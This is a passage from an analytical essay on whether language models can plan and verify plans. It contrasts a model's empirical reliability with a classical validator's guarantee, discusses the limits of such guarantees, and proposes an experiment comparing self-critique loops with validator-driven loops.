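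Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognized this in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. LLM-Modulo doesn't solve this problem, because a validator can reject every plan a model proposes without showing that no plan exists. A complete classical planner can prove that none exists, given enough time and memory, by ruling out every possibility.

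### Reliability and guarantee

A system's *reliability* is how often it is right, while a *guarantee* is an assurance that a particular answer is right. A system can have either without the other. With VAL checking its plans, the sceptics' system solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, but every plan it returned was valid. When Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own plans, it ended up with a valid one for 89.3% of the small Blocksworld problems. Its most common remaining error was to accept an invalid plan, so a user could not tell from its checks which plans were invalid.

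Better models narrow the gap in reliability between models and validators, and it could become too small to matter for most purposes, but they still don't provide a guarantee. If a model judged 1,000 plans without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on plans of that kind was below about 0.3%. That figure would not apply to a different kind of problem or show that the model's next verdict was correct. A validator's assurance comes from its program rather than from a sample of past results. Unless it has a bug, the program applies the rules correctly to each step of every plan.

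The sceptics' claim that models cannot verify plans can therefore mean two things. It may mean that models judge their own plans too poorly to improve them, an empirical claim that the DeepMind results refute for several models and domains. It may also mean that models' judgments do not guarantee that a plan is correct, which is true and which Corrêa and colleagues accept. The sceptics recognized this difference in a footnote, where Kambhampati and colleagues say that language models could in principle learn to verify plans if one does not insist on a guarantee of soundness.

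Test scores cannot settle whether the guarantee criterion is right, that is, whether a system needs a guarantee before its behaviour counts as planning.

### What a guarantee leaves out

People often plan without guarantees. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of space missions, in which people and programs each examine a proposed plan from their own point of view and can offer at most a certificate of "no objection". We still say that NASA plans its missions, even though nobody proves that the plans will work.

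A classical planner's guarantee is also limited to the description the planner received. In Kambhampati's phrase, it holds "modulo the input model". If a PDDL file for a delivery company leaves out fuel, a planner can return a provably valid plan that would leave a truck out of fuel halfway to its destination.

The same limit applies to LLM-Modulo, where the language model may have helped to write the rules. In the travel-planning study, language models successfully wrote some of the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues want human experts to approve such rules before anyone relies on them. The assurance therefore depends on people, who can overlook something, as well as on a program that can't make exceptions.

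The guarantee is still useful because it removes one source of error, mistakes in applying the rules, though it leaves mistakes in the rules themselves. A language model with wide general knowledge might even help correct the rules, for example by prompting a check on whether the trucks need fuel. But the narrowness of the guarantee is another reason to leave it out of the definition of planning, since a planner working from a wrong description would still meet that requirement.

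### Testing current models on their own mistakes

The experiments on self-criticism used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and models of similar age or older. Models that write long reasoning traces may already do some of this checking before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues tested much newer models, but a validator judged the plans, so the scores don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could have identified its own failed plans.

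An experiment could find out as follows:

1. A current model writes plans for problems of increasing size, in published and unpublished domains. A validator records which plans are valid, but the model doesn't see the result.
2. In a new conversation, the model judges each plan. The researchers count how many valid and how many invalid plans it accepts.
3. The model then revises its plans in two separate loops with the same number of rounds. Its own verdicts control one loop, and the validator's control the other.
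4. Some of the problems have no solution, and the model may say so.

A test of self-checking has to use the model's own invalid plans, because these are probably the hardest for it to recognize. ACPBench mostly uses sequences that a program has corrupted at random. But Pushkin and Abbé found that models repeatedly make the same wrong move in certain puzzle positions. A model that misunderstands a rule while planning may misunderstand it in the same way while checking, and then five votes from it would confirm the mistake.

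If the two loops gave nearly equal results even on long plans in new domains, the sceptics would be wrong about self-criticism. If the model accepted more and more of its invalid plans as the problems became longer or less familiar, the sceptics would be right that it needs an outside verifier. The second step would also test the retrieval hypothesis by showing whether the model judges plans better than it writes them.
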